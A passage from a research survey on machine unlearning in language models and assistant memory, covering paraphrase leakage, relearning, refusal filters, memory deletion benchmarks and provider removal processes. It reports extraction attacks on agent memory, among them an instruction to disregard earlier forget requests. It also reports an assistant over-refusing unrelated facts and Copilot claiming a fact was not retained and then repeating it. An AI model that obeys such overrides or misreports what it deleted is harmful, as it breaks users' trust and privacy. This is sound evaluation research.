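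UnHype would be hard to adapt, since its hypernetwork would have to predict from a question about migraine that the answer would involve the infusion. TILDE is more promising because it scores the output, regardless of how the user asked for it, and the formula for its target works for sentences as well as pictures. PURGE, which rewards answers that avoid a list of terms, already does something similar. But text still lacks a good scorer. The hospital would need one that can tell an answer recommending the infusion from one warning against it, and those two answers may share nearly all their words.

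## Stress tests: does the forgetting reach the whole concept and stop there?

A model can fail a forgetting request in two ways. It may still give the withdrawn infusion's dose when a nurse words the question differently, or it may lose the dose along with much of its other information about migraine. Most of the experiments so far tested for the first failure with questions close to the forget set, and for the second with broad exams such as MMLU. Stress tests use harder questions to check for both failures.

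### Why the answer comes back as a paraphrase

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO to make a small model forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors. When asked which language one of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in, the model originally answered that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, it still answered, "She mainly writes in English." Two measures nonetheless suggested that the unlearning had worked. The probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with a reference, fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

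The cause is simple arithmetic. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so whatever one answer loses, others gain. Suppose someone asks how long the infusion takes, and an algorithm lowers only the first answer in this invented example:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The infusion runs over two hours | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| It takes two hours | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| About 120 minutes | 0.06 | 0.20 |
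| All wrong answers together | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The model now almost never gives the target answer, yet the chance of a correct answer has only fallen from 96 to 87 per cent. The example assumes that the lost probability spreads in proportion to what each answer had before. Gradient ascent can do worse, because in its simplest form each step raises the raw score of every alternative by an amount proportional to its current probability. The score of a likely paraphrase therefore rises more than that of an unlikely wrong answer.

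Li, Wang and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. To check that it was common, they sampled many answers from the original model and had another language model judge how close each was in meaning to the target. The most likely answers were the closest. After unlearning, NPO's answers were nearly as close as those, and much closer than a retrained model's. Gradient ascent also moved probability to paraphrases at first, but then it suppressed the paraphrases too, until the model just repeated the word "always". That output scores zero on ROUGE-L, a perfect result if low scores count as forgetting. In *Between Suppression and Collapse*, Makovska and Fletcher (2026) similarly warn that a model that reproduces less of a narrative may be refusing, stopping early or looping.

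The remedy is to make the paraphrases less likely as well. One version of the method lowers the probability of the model's top alternatives for each next token, and another samples whole high-confidence answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. Yamashita and colleagues' triplet method similarly prompts the partly unlearned model again in each round. On TOFU's 10 per cent task with an 8-billion-parameter model, sampling whole answers scored 0.64 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.63 for NPO and 0.65 for the retrained model. The gain was clearer on WMDP. Both methods brought biosecurity accuracy close to guessing, but the model scored 54 per cent on MMLU after whole-answer sampling and 44 per cent after NPO.

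### Facts that let a model work out the answer

Suppressing paraphrases of a fact doesn't help when the model can infer it from other facts. Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, imagine a company that wants its model to forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million. Another training document mentions that Acme's largest strategic investment this year is worth about $850 million. Nobody listed that document as something to forget, so the model can still infer the price from it.

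Their method, GraphSU, looks for such documents in the fine-tuning data:

1. It links training examples that share names, relations or values, that have similar meanings, or that push the model in similar directions during training.
2. It gives the requested examples a score and lets the score spread along the links, weakening with distance.
3. It adds the highest-scoring neighbours to the forget set, at no more than about a third of full strength.

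Khan and colleagues then asked about each target in several ways, including paraphrases, fill-in-the-blank sentences and questions about related facts. They counted a leak when the model's reply was very close in meaning to the target. The table gives the percentage of TOFU prompts that leaked, with the same forget loss in both columns:

| Model and request | Requested examples only | With related examples |
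|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, whole answers | 93.3 | 46.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium, everything about a person | 96.3 | 54.6 |
| GPT-2 Medium, part of an answer | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, whole answers | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, everything about a person | 25.1 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, part of an answer | 94.3 | 87.0 |

The first row is weaker evidence that related examples matter than it looks. In a companion experiment, GPT-2 leaked on 91 per cent of prompts before any unlearning, so training on the requested examples alone had apparently achieved nothing. Leakage also fell for every type of question, and some of that drop may come from a stronger update overall. Answers to retained questions also got much worse. Their overlap with the correct answers was 42 per cent after GraphSU, compared with 73 per cent before unlearning in the companion experiment.

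The results are weakest when the model has to forget only part of an answer. These results matter most to the hospital, which wants to remove the infusion's dose but keep the warning about heart damage.

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) worked with larger models and measured the trade-off directly. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is the father of both. Their method first has the model list facts related to the target, and reads its internal activations to find names missing from its answers. It then looks for a minimum cut, the set of facts that breaks every route to the target while removing as little as possible.

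If the model also knows that Molly is the mother of both Ron and Ginny, there are two routes. Each route needs two facts, so removing one fact from each is enough. The method weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and removes the facts that break both routes with the lowest total weight. If the confidences are 0.9 for each parent's link to Ron, 0.8 for Arthur's link to Ginny and 0.7 for Molly's, the method removes the two links to Ginny, for a total of 1.5, compared with 3.3 for removing all four facts.

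They tested 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. "Routes broken" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the model lost the facts that each route depends on. "Nearby facts" is the share of other facts about the same characters that the model answered as before. These results are for NPO with a retain loss:

| Forget set | Qwen3.5 27B: routes broken | Nearby facts | Gemma 4 31B: routes broken | Nearby facts |
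|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The minimum cut was a good compromise on Qwen and a modest one on Gemma. It worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average score for routes broken fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

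The table understates the method's collateral loss, because the nearby facts exclude every supporting fact. A model that forgets who Ginny's parents are loses nothing on this measure, although nobody asked it to forget them. Some collateral loss is unavoidable if a fact has to become impossible to infer, and a requester should probably see the list of extra facts before agreeing to it. The score for routes broken measures only whether the model retains the supporting facts, not whether it would combine them.

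In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning holds up on questions that need several steps. For instance, they asked on which continent a person held citizenship, without naming the country that the model was supposed to forget. They used six forms of reasoning and measured how much of the original accuracy each unlearning method removed. On Llama 3.1 8B, gradient ascent removed 72 per cent of the original accuracy on direct questions but only 33 per cent on questions answered by elimination. Subtracting a task vector removed 59 per cent on direct questions and 28 per cent on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

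Answers to indirect questions weren't always harder to suppress, though. RMU cut accuracy by 22 per cent on direct questions and by 81 per cent on elimination questions. A large drop can also mean that the model has become worse at reasoning in general. One method in the study, PALU, halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test. *GONE* (2026) therefore combines multi-step questions about the target with questions about neighbouring facts that the model should keep.

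### Answers that return after later training

A hospital will keep training its assistant after making it forget the infusion, and the new data may bring the old answers back. Researchers call this benign relearning when the new data is harmless and doesn't contain the forgotten answers. The usual explanation was that the new data shared a topic with the forgotten data.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that shared wording matters more than shared topic in restoring forgotten answers. They used gradient ascent to make a model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether further training restored the authors' full names. They trained one copy of the model on other facts about the same ten people, such as their birthplaces, and another on questions asking for the full names of different people. When the gradient ascent had run long enough, training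 on the other facts restored none of the forgotten names, while training on the name questions quickly restored them.

They attribute the name's return to stock phrases in TOFU's answers, such as "The full name of the author is", which come just before the name. Every example in the forget set reinforced the same phrasing, so unlearning lowered the phrase's probability more than the name's. Harmless questions with the same wording then restored the phrase, and the model gave the name after it.

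They also re-examined an earlier benchmark that had found a strong effect of topic. Its on-topic datasets were larger, so models trained on them for longer. With equal training, most of the difference disappeared, and for Harry Potter even meaningless filler text restored about as much forgotten knowledge as text about the books. A theoretical paper, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), still gives topic a role, since related text can affect the model in much the same way as the forgotten text did. The two accounts are compatible if both topic and wording make the new training resemble the old. Both the theory and the TOFU experiment cover only knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning.

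If rigid wording causes the problem, varying it should help. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in many different forms before unlearning. After enough unlearning, the names no longer returned. The model also forgot in fewer steps, so there was less damage, and its average score on the other TOFU authors was 0.31 instead of 0.16, though that is still low. Rewriting the questions takes little effort, and any developer can do it with a forget set. The hospital has particular reason to vary its wording, because guidelines tend to state every dose in the same sentence pattern, and next month's guidelines will use that pattern too.

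Some researchers use a harsher test and train the model again on the forgotten material. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent, NPO or "I don't know" training recovered the material rapidly. The paper's own method resisted better, but not as well as retraining a model without the material. A model that had never seen the material would also learn it from such training, so relearning is evidence of surviving knowledge only if it happens faster than that. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) notes that a developer could make forgetting last by making the model hard to train on anything, so it tests whether the model can still learn new tasks.

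### Removing a harmful use and keeping the legitimate one

Collateral loss is easiest to miss when it falls within the concept being forgotten. A security team may want a model that explains how phishing works so that staff can recognise it, but won't write phishing emails. TOFU would not test whether unlearning had stopped the emails and kept the explanations, because its forget and retain sets are about different people.

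Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark from 2,583 pairs of examples covering 68 concepts, the most common being cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Each pair has a harmful use of a concept and a legitimate one. The harmful answers came from an existing dataset written by GPT-3.5, and GPT-5 wrote the legitimate counterparts. Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both halves, then used the harmful half as the forget set and the legitimate half as the retain set. GPT-5.4 judged the models' answers to new questions for harm and helpfulness, and the separation score is helpfulness minus harm. For Llama 3.1 8B:

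| Model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained to refuse harmful questions | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Trained on the legitimate half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

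Gradient ascent removed the harm but also most of the helpfulness. RMU did best among the unlearning methods but achieved only half the separation of the model in the last row, which was never trained on the harmful half of the data. Refusal training also beat every unlearning method, but it had the advantage of example refusals, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the refusing model could still produce the harmful answers.

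The choice of method had little effect on which concepts a model separated well. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. A smaller forget set also barely changed the scores.

The setup may make the task easier than it looks, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently and a model could tell the halves apart by style. The original Llama, an ordinary chat assistant, oddly scored only 0.26 for helpfulness on harmless questions, so the judge may have been rewarding answers that resembled the fine-tuning data. The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism, because Kale and Harris excluded concepts with no legitimate side.

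It is still the closest existing test of a request with a limit, like the hospital's. Each pair included an example on either side of the limit, which is far more guidance than a written request provides, but the models still had trouble staying within it.

Other tests check whether a model can forget one subject and keep its neighbours. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) supplements MMLU with "boundary" questions, which are harmless but much closer to the removed knowledge. For image generators, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) found that its method needed a list of related concepts to preserve. Without one, it erased the target almost completely, but also erased a broad range of similar concepts. The loss of songs in CleanSlate fits this pattern, since the retain set contained only encyclopaedia text.

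### What a low score is evidence of

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No want to reserve the word "unlearning" for record deletion, and they also object to how researchers measure it. A model that fails to answer may have lost the information, or it may have learned to refuse, answer wrongly or change the subject. A lower score isn't always better, because a model retrained without a document might still give a partly correct answer from other sources. A model that refuses everything would score zero and be further from the retrained model.

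Of the main benchmarks they apply this to, TOFU comes out best. Its comparison with a retrained model uses the probability of the correct answer relative to wrong ones, so a model can't pass just by refusing to answer. But several later papers use TOFU's questions without the retrained model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. MUSE uses a retrained model to judge privacy leakage, but for memorised text and facts it treats lower word overlap as better, without checking how much overlap the retrained model would have.

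RWKU, which tests whether models can forget famous people, has no retrained model for comparison. Its fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions are useful for testing how well suppression holds up, but they don't show that the knowledge has been removed. WMDP doesn't start from a defined part of the training data, so lower accuracy on its questions shows only that the model does worse in hazardous subjects.

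Yoon, Jun and No would keep these scores but also report how far the unlearned model is from a reference model. They would use new tasks to test skills that the deleted data may have taught, and check whether harmless later training restores the information in the unlearned model but not in the reference.

Many people may not care what remains in the weights as long as it stays out of the model's outputs. Yoon, Jun and No accept that this is often enough when the aim is only to control outputs, but say it is not enough when the requester needs the data's influence removed or needs the forgetting to survive later changes to the model.

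For concept requests, the reply is mostly right. The hospital wants the advice to stop, and matching a model retrained without the 214 documents wouldn't achieve that. But a low score isn't enough to establish non-disclosure. The model that answered "She mainly writes in English" disclosed the fact and still got a low ROUGE-L score. A developer who promises only non-disclosure still has to test paraphrases, indirect questions and the model's behaviour after its next update. The reply fails when a developer publishes the weights, because other people can then train the model further.

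*Learning What to Forget* (2026) recommends measuring three things together: how thorough the forgetting is, whether it survives small changes to the prompt, and what else the model has lost. The right test for each depends on the request:

| Request | Main test | Also check |
|---|---|---|
| Delete these 214 documents | Comparison with a model retrained without them, as in TOFU's forget quality | Knowledge that the retrained model would keep |
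| Stop revealing a fact about a person | Reworded, fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions, as in RWKU, scored by meaning | Facts about related people |
| Make a fact impossible to infer | Multi-step questions, as used by Qian and colleagues | Which supporting facts the model lost |
| Stop reciting a song or book | Probability of the exact words, as in CleanSlate | Other works, and questions about this one |
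| Remove harmful uses of a subject | Paired harmful and legitimate questions, as in *ConceptGuard* | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Remove a hazardous field before publishing the weights | WMDP accuracy, before and after further training | Boundary questions as well as MMLU |
| Stop recommending a withdrawn treatment | Patients' questions that never name it, repeated after each update | The safety warning and the current alternatives |

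## Studies of running assistants: forgetting asked for in conversation

People who want a chatbot to forget something usually just tell it to. Typing "forget where I live" doesn't start a training run, so the request can change only what surrounds the model. The information itself may be in any of three places:

- the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next
- the prompt, which contains the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and anything else that a program passes to the model with a question
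- a stored memory, which is a database of past messages or notes from which a program copies relevant entries into the prompt

Deleting a memory entry can remove a fact that only the user supplied, but memory deletions, instructions and filters can't remove anything the model learned in training. A good score for one of these methods therefore describes how the whole assistant behaves and isn't evidence that the weights have changed.

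### Instructions to act as if ignorant

The simplest approach, which Liu called "just ask", is to ask the model to forget. Researchers have tested it mostly with dates, because they want to know whether a model can forecast events it has already read about. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) told three models to answer as if their training had ended in an earlier year. The instruction worked on about 82.5 per cent of direct factual questions, such as who the US president is. It also moved about 70 per cent of word definitions towards an older meaning. For example, a model might define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.

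Asking a model to answer as of an earlier date worked on only 19.2 per cent of questions about the consequences of later events. For example, a model answering as of 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that delayed them. Models trained to reason at length did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 per cent, compared with at most 15 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

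*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more sensitive test and found that better reasoning does not solve the problem. Nine models were given 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions and told to use only knowledge from before 2023. The answers to 201 of the questions came out before any model's training data ended, and the answers to the other 276 came out after every model's training data had ended. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap between them.

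The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions about events after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

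Reasoning models kept a larger gap than the others (0.086 against 0.064), even though 98.8 per cent of their written reasoning did not mention later events. The two studies' results are probably compatible, because a reasoning model can work out which of two answers an ignorant person would choose while its own estimates still depend on what it learned. An assistant told to act as if it had never heard of the hospital's migraine infusion might stop naming the treatment but still rate a similar drug too highly.

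### Wrong labels in the prompt

Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use the prompt for record deletion. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and one reviewer wants their review deleted. The prompt then contains:

1. the reviewer's text with the wrong label
2. two to six other reviews with the right labels
3. the new review that the model has to classify

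A model tends to be unusually confident about examples it trained on. The wrong label lowers that confidence for the reviewer's text, and the correct examples keep that label from having too large an effect. The method worked less well when Pawelczyk and colleagues left the label unchanged or used somebody else's review with a wrong label.

They tested the method with an attacker who tries to tell the treated model from one that never trained on the record. An attacker who accepts 1 per cent false alarms would detect 1 per cent of treated models by blind guessing. The method came closer to that level than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons. For ten deletions from a question-answering model, detection fell from 2.47 to 1.40 per cent, which removed most of an already small leak, but accuracy on other questions fell sharply, from 72.2 to 60.3 per cent.

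*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that producing wrong outputs isn't true forgetting, and that most of the tests measured text classification instead of knowledge. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) adds that prompts designed for one situation may not work in another. Like "just ask", the method keeps the unwanted record in the prompt, which gets longer with each request. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a prompt from a model's outputs.

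### Refusing questions that resemble a request

A filter can avoid long prompts by checking each question before the model answers it. Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), in *CURaTE*, store each forgetting request as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user sends a prompt $p$, the program computes its embedding $U(p)$ and compares it with the stored embeddings $U(f_i)$. The assistant refuses if

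$$\max_i \cos\big(U(p), U(f_i)\big) \ge \delta.$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, and $\delta$ is a threshold the developer chooses. If $\delta$ is 0.8 and the closest stored request scores 0.91, the user gets a reply such as "I don't know". If the closest scores 0.6, the model answers as usual.

Training the embedder is the difficult part, because it has to recognise rewordings of a question without matching different questions that use similar words. Bae and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions. "How long does the infusion take?" and "How much time should I allow for the infusion?" should end up close together, and "How long does the infusion keep in the fridge?" should be further away. This training happens once, before any requests arrive.

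Bae and colleagues asked reworded questions about TOFU's invented authors and measured how much of the correct wording the answers contained. After three rounds of requests, the score had fallen from 0.51 to 0.04 for the forgotten authors, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for the others. With NPO, the scores were 0.07 and 0.82, respectively. In another test, adding a round of requests took 0.04 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for gradient ascent.

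Across four benchmarks, about one refusal in ten was for a harmless question, and about 7 per cent of the questions the filter should have blocked got through. It did worst on questions about common misconceptions, where the score on harmless lookalike questions fell from 0.70 to 0.59. Bae and colleagues didn't fully test deliberate attempts to get round the filter, or the thousands of requests a large company might receive.

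The rule also checks only the question, so a question about severe migraine that never names the infusion may get past it. A nurse who asks whether the infusion is safe may get a refusal instead of the warning about heart damage. Bae and colleagues call their approach "behavioral unlearning" and acknowledge that it is meant more to control the model's output than to erase its knowledge.

### Asking an assistant's memory to forget

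Deletion from a stored memory ought to be easier, since a memory has separate entries that a program can remove. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, tested whether assistants do this when a user asks in ordinary language. They invented 50 users with about 60 facts each and had language models write conversations between each user and an assistant over many sessions. The longest ran to 3,500 turns. The conversations contain 135 forgetting requests:

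| Type of request | Example of what to forget | Number |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | A medical check-up in December 2024 | 32 |
| Several facts | A study plan and a favourite cycling trail | 23 |
| A category | All financial information | 26 |
| An inference | How long the user has lived at their address, which they never stated | 13 |
| A period | Everything from around June 2024 | 20 |
| A replacement | A taste for Thai, Mexican and vegetarian restaurants, now that the user prefers Italian | 21 |

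Each conversation has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. If an assistant can't recall a fact even after the control conversation, it never stored the fact, so the result doesn't count as forgetting. After each conversation, Xie and colleagues asked about the target fact and three unrelated facts, and checked whether the assistant could still learn a similar new fact. They also tried five ways to extract the target fact, including yes-or-no guesses and an instruction to disregard earlier requests to forget.

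They tested six memory systems, plus a "full context" assistant that has no separate memory and receives the whole conversation in its prompt. The table gives results for two of the three language models they used. "Forgotten" is the percentage of questions about the target that the assistant handled correctly, and "preserved" is the percentage of unrelated facts it recalled both with and without the requests to forget.

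| System | GPT-5.6 Luna: forgotten | GPT-5.6 Luna: preserved | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash: forgotten | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash: preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26.8 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Naive RAG | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| LangMem | 37.9 | 20.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 17.0 | 86.7 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 | 59.3 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 88.0 | 12.9 | 94.0 |
| SimpleMem | 16.1 | 82.7 | 17.9 | 84.7 |

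No system scored above 14.7 per cent for forgetting with Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, or above 35.7 per cent for resisting extraction with any model.

The best system fully satisfied 1.5 per cent of requests, or two out of 135, and most satisfied none. This measure is very strict, because a request passes only if the assistant gets every question about it right, as well as three about unrelated facts, for a total of about fifteen questions on average. Even an assistant that got each question right 90 per cent of the time would pass only about a fifth of requests, if its mistakes were independent. The separate scores, which are more informative, are also poor.

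In most of the memory systems, the request to forget didn't change the stored entries. Naive RAG saves each message and later retrieves the ones most similar to a question, so it saved "forget my address" as another message and kept the address. SimpleMem condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them. LightMem updates its notes only offline, which is too late for a request made during the conversation. A-MEM can rewrite an old note when a related message arrives but can't delete it.

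Mem0 deletes entries only when its process for comparing new messages with old notes triggers a deletion. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it forgot none of the single facts. LangMem was the only system that could remove entries on request during a conversation. The feature is off by default, so Xie and colleagues turned it on. Even then, LangMem could remove only the notes it happened to retrieve at that moment.

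LangMem scored low on preservation with GPT-5.6 Luna for two reasons. It deleted things nobody had asked it to delete, such as a user's street address. It had also stored only about half of the target facts, so it was probably missing many of the unrelated ones too. The full-context assistant can't delete anything, so it can only follow the instruction in its prompt. With DeepSeek, it followed that instruction too broadly. In 66 of its 81 failures on unrelated facts, it replied that it didn't have the information. With GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored only 9.7 per cent for resisting the instruction to disregard earlier requests.

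Requests about a category or a period were the hardest, because they cover entries scattered across the memory. When asked to replace a preference, every system gave the new one at least 61.9 per cent of the time with the two stronger models. But the old preference often remained in the memory, and no system scored above 30.5 per cent when attackers tried to extract it.

The conversations are synthetic, and Xie and colleagues deliberately tested only requests made in the chat. Deleting an entry from a settings page may work better.

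### Finding the messages that depend on a deleted one

Deleting the right entry may not be enough, because an assistant reuses what users tell it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants with long-term memory, describes a benchmark that tests whether changing one fact also updates the facts that depend on it. The memory systems succeeded on 3 per cent of one kind of task and 1 per cent of another.

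Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, gives examples of information surviving attempts to delete it in three commercial assistants, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. ChatGPT lets users delete whole conversations and entries in its saved memory, but not single messages. Copilot lets them delete conversations and individual saved facts, and Gemini lets them delete individual prompts. In one example, Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but mentioned it again because the fact was still in the chat history.

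Suppose a user writes "I live in Paris" and later asks questions whose answers depend on the city. Deleting the first message and the assistant's acknowledgement leaves the later answers, which may still reveal where the user lives. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, therefore records which earlier messages the model received when it wrote each reply. If $R(m)$ is the set of replies written with message $m$ in the prompt, the messages to delete are

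$$\mathrm{Dep}(m) = \{m\} \cup \bigcup_{m' \in R(m)} \mathrm{Dep}(m').$$

In the Paris example, the user's statement is message 1. The program had included it in the prompt for replies 2, 4 and 8, so all four messages are removed. Reply 6 is kept because the model wrote it without seeing any of them.

This rule would delete almost everything in an ordinary chatbot, which passes the recent conversation to the model each time. DeLLM instead gives the model at most the five most relevant earlier messages. On questions about long conversations between two people, this lowered accuracy from 84 to 79 per cent with one small model and from 76 to 69 per cent with another, compared with giving the models the whole conversation.

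Ohrimenko gave assistants facts about 100 invented people and then asked them to remove one fact about each. An ordinary assistant with memory still answered 96 per cent of questions about those facts with one model and 98.5 per cent with the other. DeLLM answered 2.5 per cent with both, close to the 1 to 2 per cent that the models could guess without memory, and it lost none of the facts it was supposed to keep. Deleting messages by similarity alone matched DeLLM's deletion rate only by removing so much that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to about 26 per cent.

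One ordinary assistant's score on questions about TOFU's invented authors rose from 89 to 95 per cent after the deletion requests. Ohrimenko suggests this happened because the requests repeated the facts and brought them closer to the questions.

These tests specified the message to remove. A request such as "forget where I live" is harder, since the user may also have written that they usually run beside the Seine. DeLLM doesn't track links between a user's own messages, and a broader search might delete too much. Ohrimenko proposes showing the user every message the system would remove, with the reason for each, and asking for confirmation first. She didn't test this, but it addresses a problem that most of the methods in earlier sections leave to the developer. The user could see that a request covers the message about the Seine but not a restaurant recommendation, and correct the selection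 before anything is deleted.

### Models that keep their facts in a database

DeLLM can delete only what users have told an assistant. A limited-memory language model extends deletion to general knowledge. Its developers train it to look facts up in an external database instead of storing them in its weights, so deleting an entry should make the model forget that fact.

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026), Raeesi and Roed tested whether one small model, with 382 million parameters, could still give facts deleted from its database. They asked each question with the full database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off, which tests the weights alone. Without lookups, the model gave the deleted answer for only 0.11 per cent of the 12,228 deletions.

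With lookups on, the figure was 0.7 per cent for the model's own database but 13.6 per cent for small databases that contained other routes to the same answer. For example, after Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model found Washington in an entry for the seat of government. The 13.6 per cent is worse than it sounds, because the model had answered only about 33 per cent of those questions correctly before the deletions. The program also returned the nearest entry when nothing matched closely, which probably made such recoveries more common.

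Unlike the other results in this section, the 0.11 per cent figure is evidence about the weights. But it suggests that this model hardly learned the facts, not that it forgot them. The hospital couldn't get the same result by attaching a database to an ordinary model that had already learned about the infusion from journals.

### What providers offer

OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* lists memory controls, settings for the use of data to improve models, and privacy requests as separate options. Someone who wants ChatGPT to stop repeating what it learned about them from the web needs to make a privacy request. OpenAI's help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how. Anyone may apply, with or without an account, if the information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate.

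Applicants supply the personal details, links to chats where they appear, reasons for removal and proof of identity. Like the CNIL's procedure, this is close to a request by example. OpenAI then considers factors such as the person's role in public life, the age and sensitivity of the information, and the public interest. It may refuse, and it says it can't independently investigate disputed facts.

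OpenAI offers to stop the information from appearing in ChatGPT's answers, but doesn't explain how or promise to change the model. ChatGPT can also search the web while answering, so it might find someone's address even if the model had forgotten it. An output filter would cover text from both the model and the web.

ChatGPT has had at least one such filter. In late 2024, users noticed that it stopped with an error instead of writing certain names, including David Mayer, Jonathan Turley and Guido Scorza. eDiscovery Today's *Names That Break ChatGPT Can Cause Other Problems* (2024) summarises reporting by Benj Edwards of Ars Technica, who traced this to a hard-coded filter. The filter blocked the names in any context, so it would also have affected other people called David Mayer.

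Edwards dated the filter to April 2023, after a dispute over ChatGPT's false statements about Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. He defended that account in a comment on Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, which had dismissed it as speculation. ZME Science reported that Scorza had filed a request to be forgotten under European law, but nobody confirmed that this was why his name was blocked.

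The programmer Simon Willison (2024) highlighted that only ChatGPT's consumer apps stopped at the names. OpenAI's API, which gives developers access to its models, was unaffected. This is the best evidence that the filter sat outside the models, which could still produce the names.

OpenAI has not said publicly whether it still uses name filters for removal requests. They would be too crude for many of the requests it now invites, such as removing one outdated fact about someone whom ChatGPT can otherwise discuss. An applicant could ask the same question through the API to check whether the fact is still in the model. If the API returned the fact, it could have come from the weights or a web search. A refusal would be less informative, since OpenAI could have filtered the API too.

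## Case studies: personal identifiers, medical knowledge and outdated code

People who argue for concept requests usually cite private details, outdated medical advice and code that no longer works. Researchers have studied all three, but several of the experiments test a different request from the one that motivated them.

### Identifiers in invented biographies

*SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning competition that drew more than 100 submissions. One of its three subtasks covered personal identifiers. The organisers invented several hundred people and gave each a birthday, a US Social Security number, a phone number, an email address and a home address. To avoid exposing anyone real, they used Social Security numbers that the US doesn't issue and addresses that don't exist. A language model then wrote a short biography of each person that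 included all these details.

The organisers fine-tuned two open models to memorise 405 of these biographies, along with invented short stories and real biographies from Wikipedia. Half the documents formed the forget set and half the retain set. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on documents the teams hadn't seen. The organisers then had the models complete half-finished biographies and answer one question about each identifier.

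The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first column gives the percentage of questions about forgotten people that the model no longer answered correctly. The second gives the percentage of questions about retained people that it still answered correctly. The privacy score is 1 if a membership inference attack does no better than chance and 0 if the attack perfectly separates forgotten texts from unseen ones.

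| Team | Identifiers forgotten | Identifiers retained | Privacy score | MMLU (49.4 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (1st) | 99.8 | 99.0 | 0.85 | 44.3 |
| ZJUKLAB (2nd) | 100 | 79.9 | 0.05 | 47.1 |
| YNU (3rd) | 100 | 98.4 | 0.14 | 43.6 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus (4th) | 100 | 16.7 | 0.26 | 48.5 |

The winners used gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They trained low-rank adapters and mixed each portion of the forget set with a larger sample of the retain set. Their model lost about five points on MMLU and reportedly produced garbage for some prompts. The fourth team used a version of RMU, and its model lost most of the identifiers it was supposed to keep.

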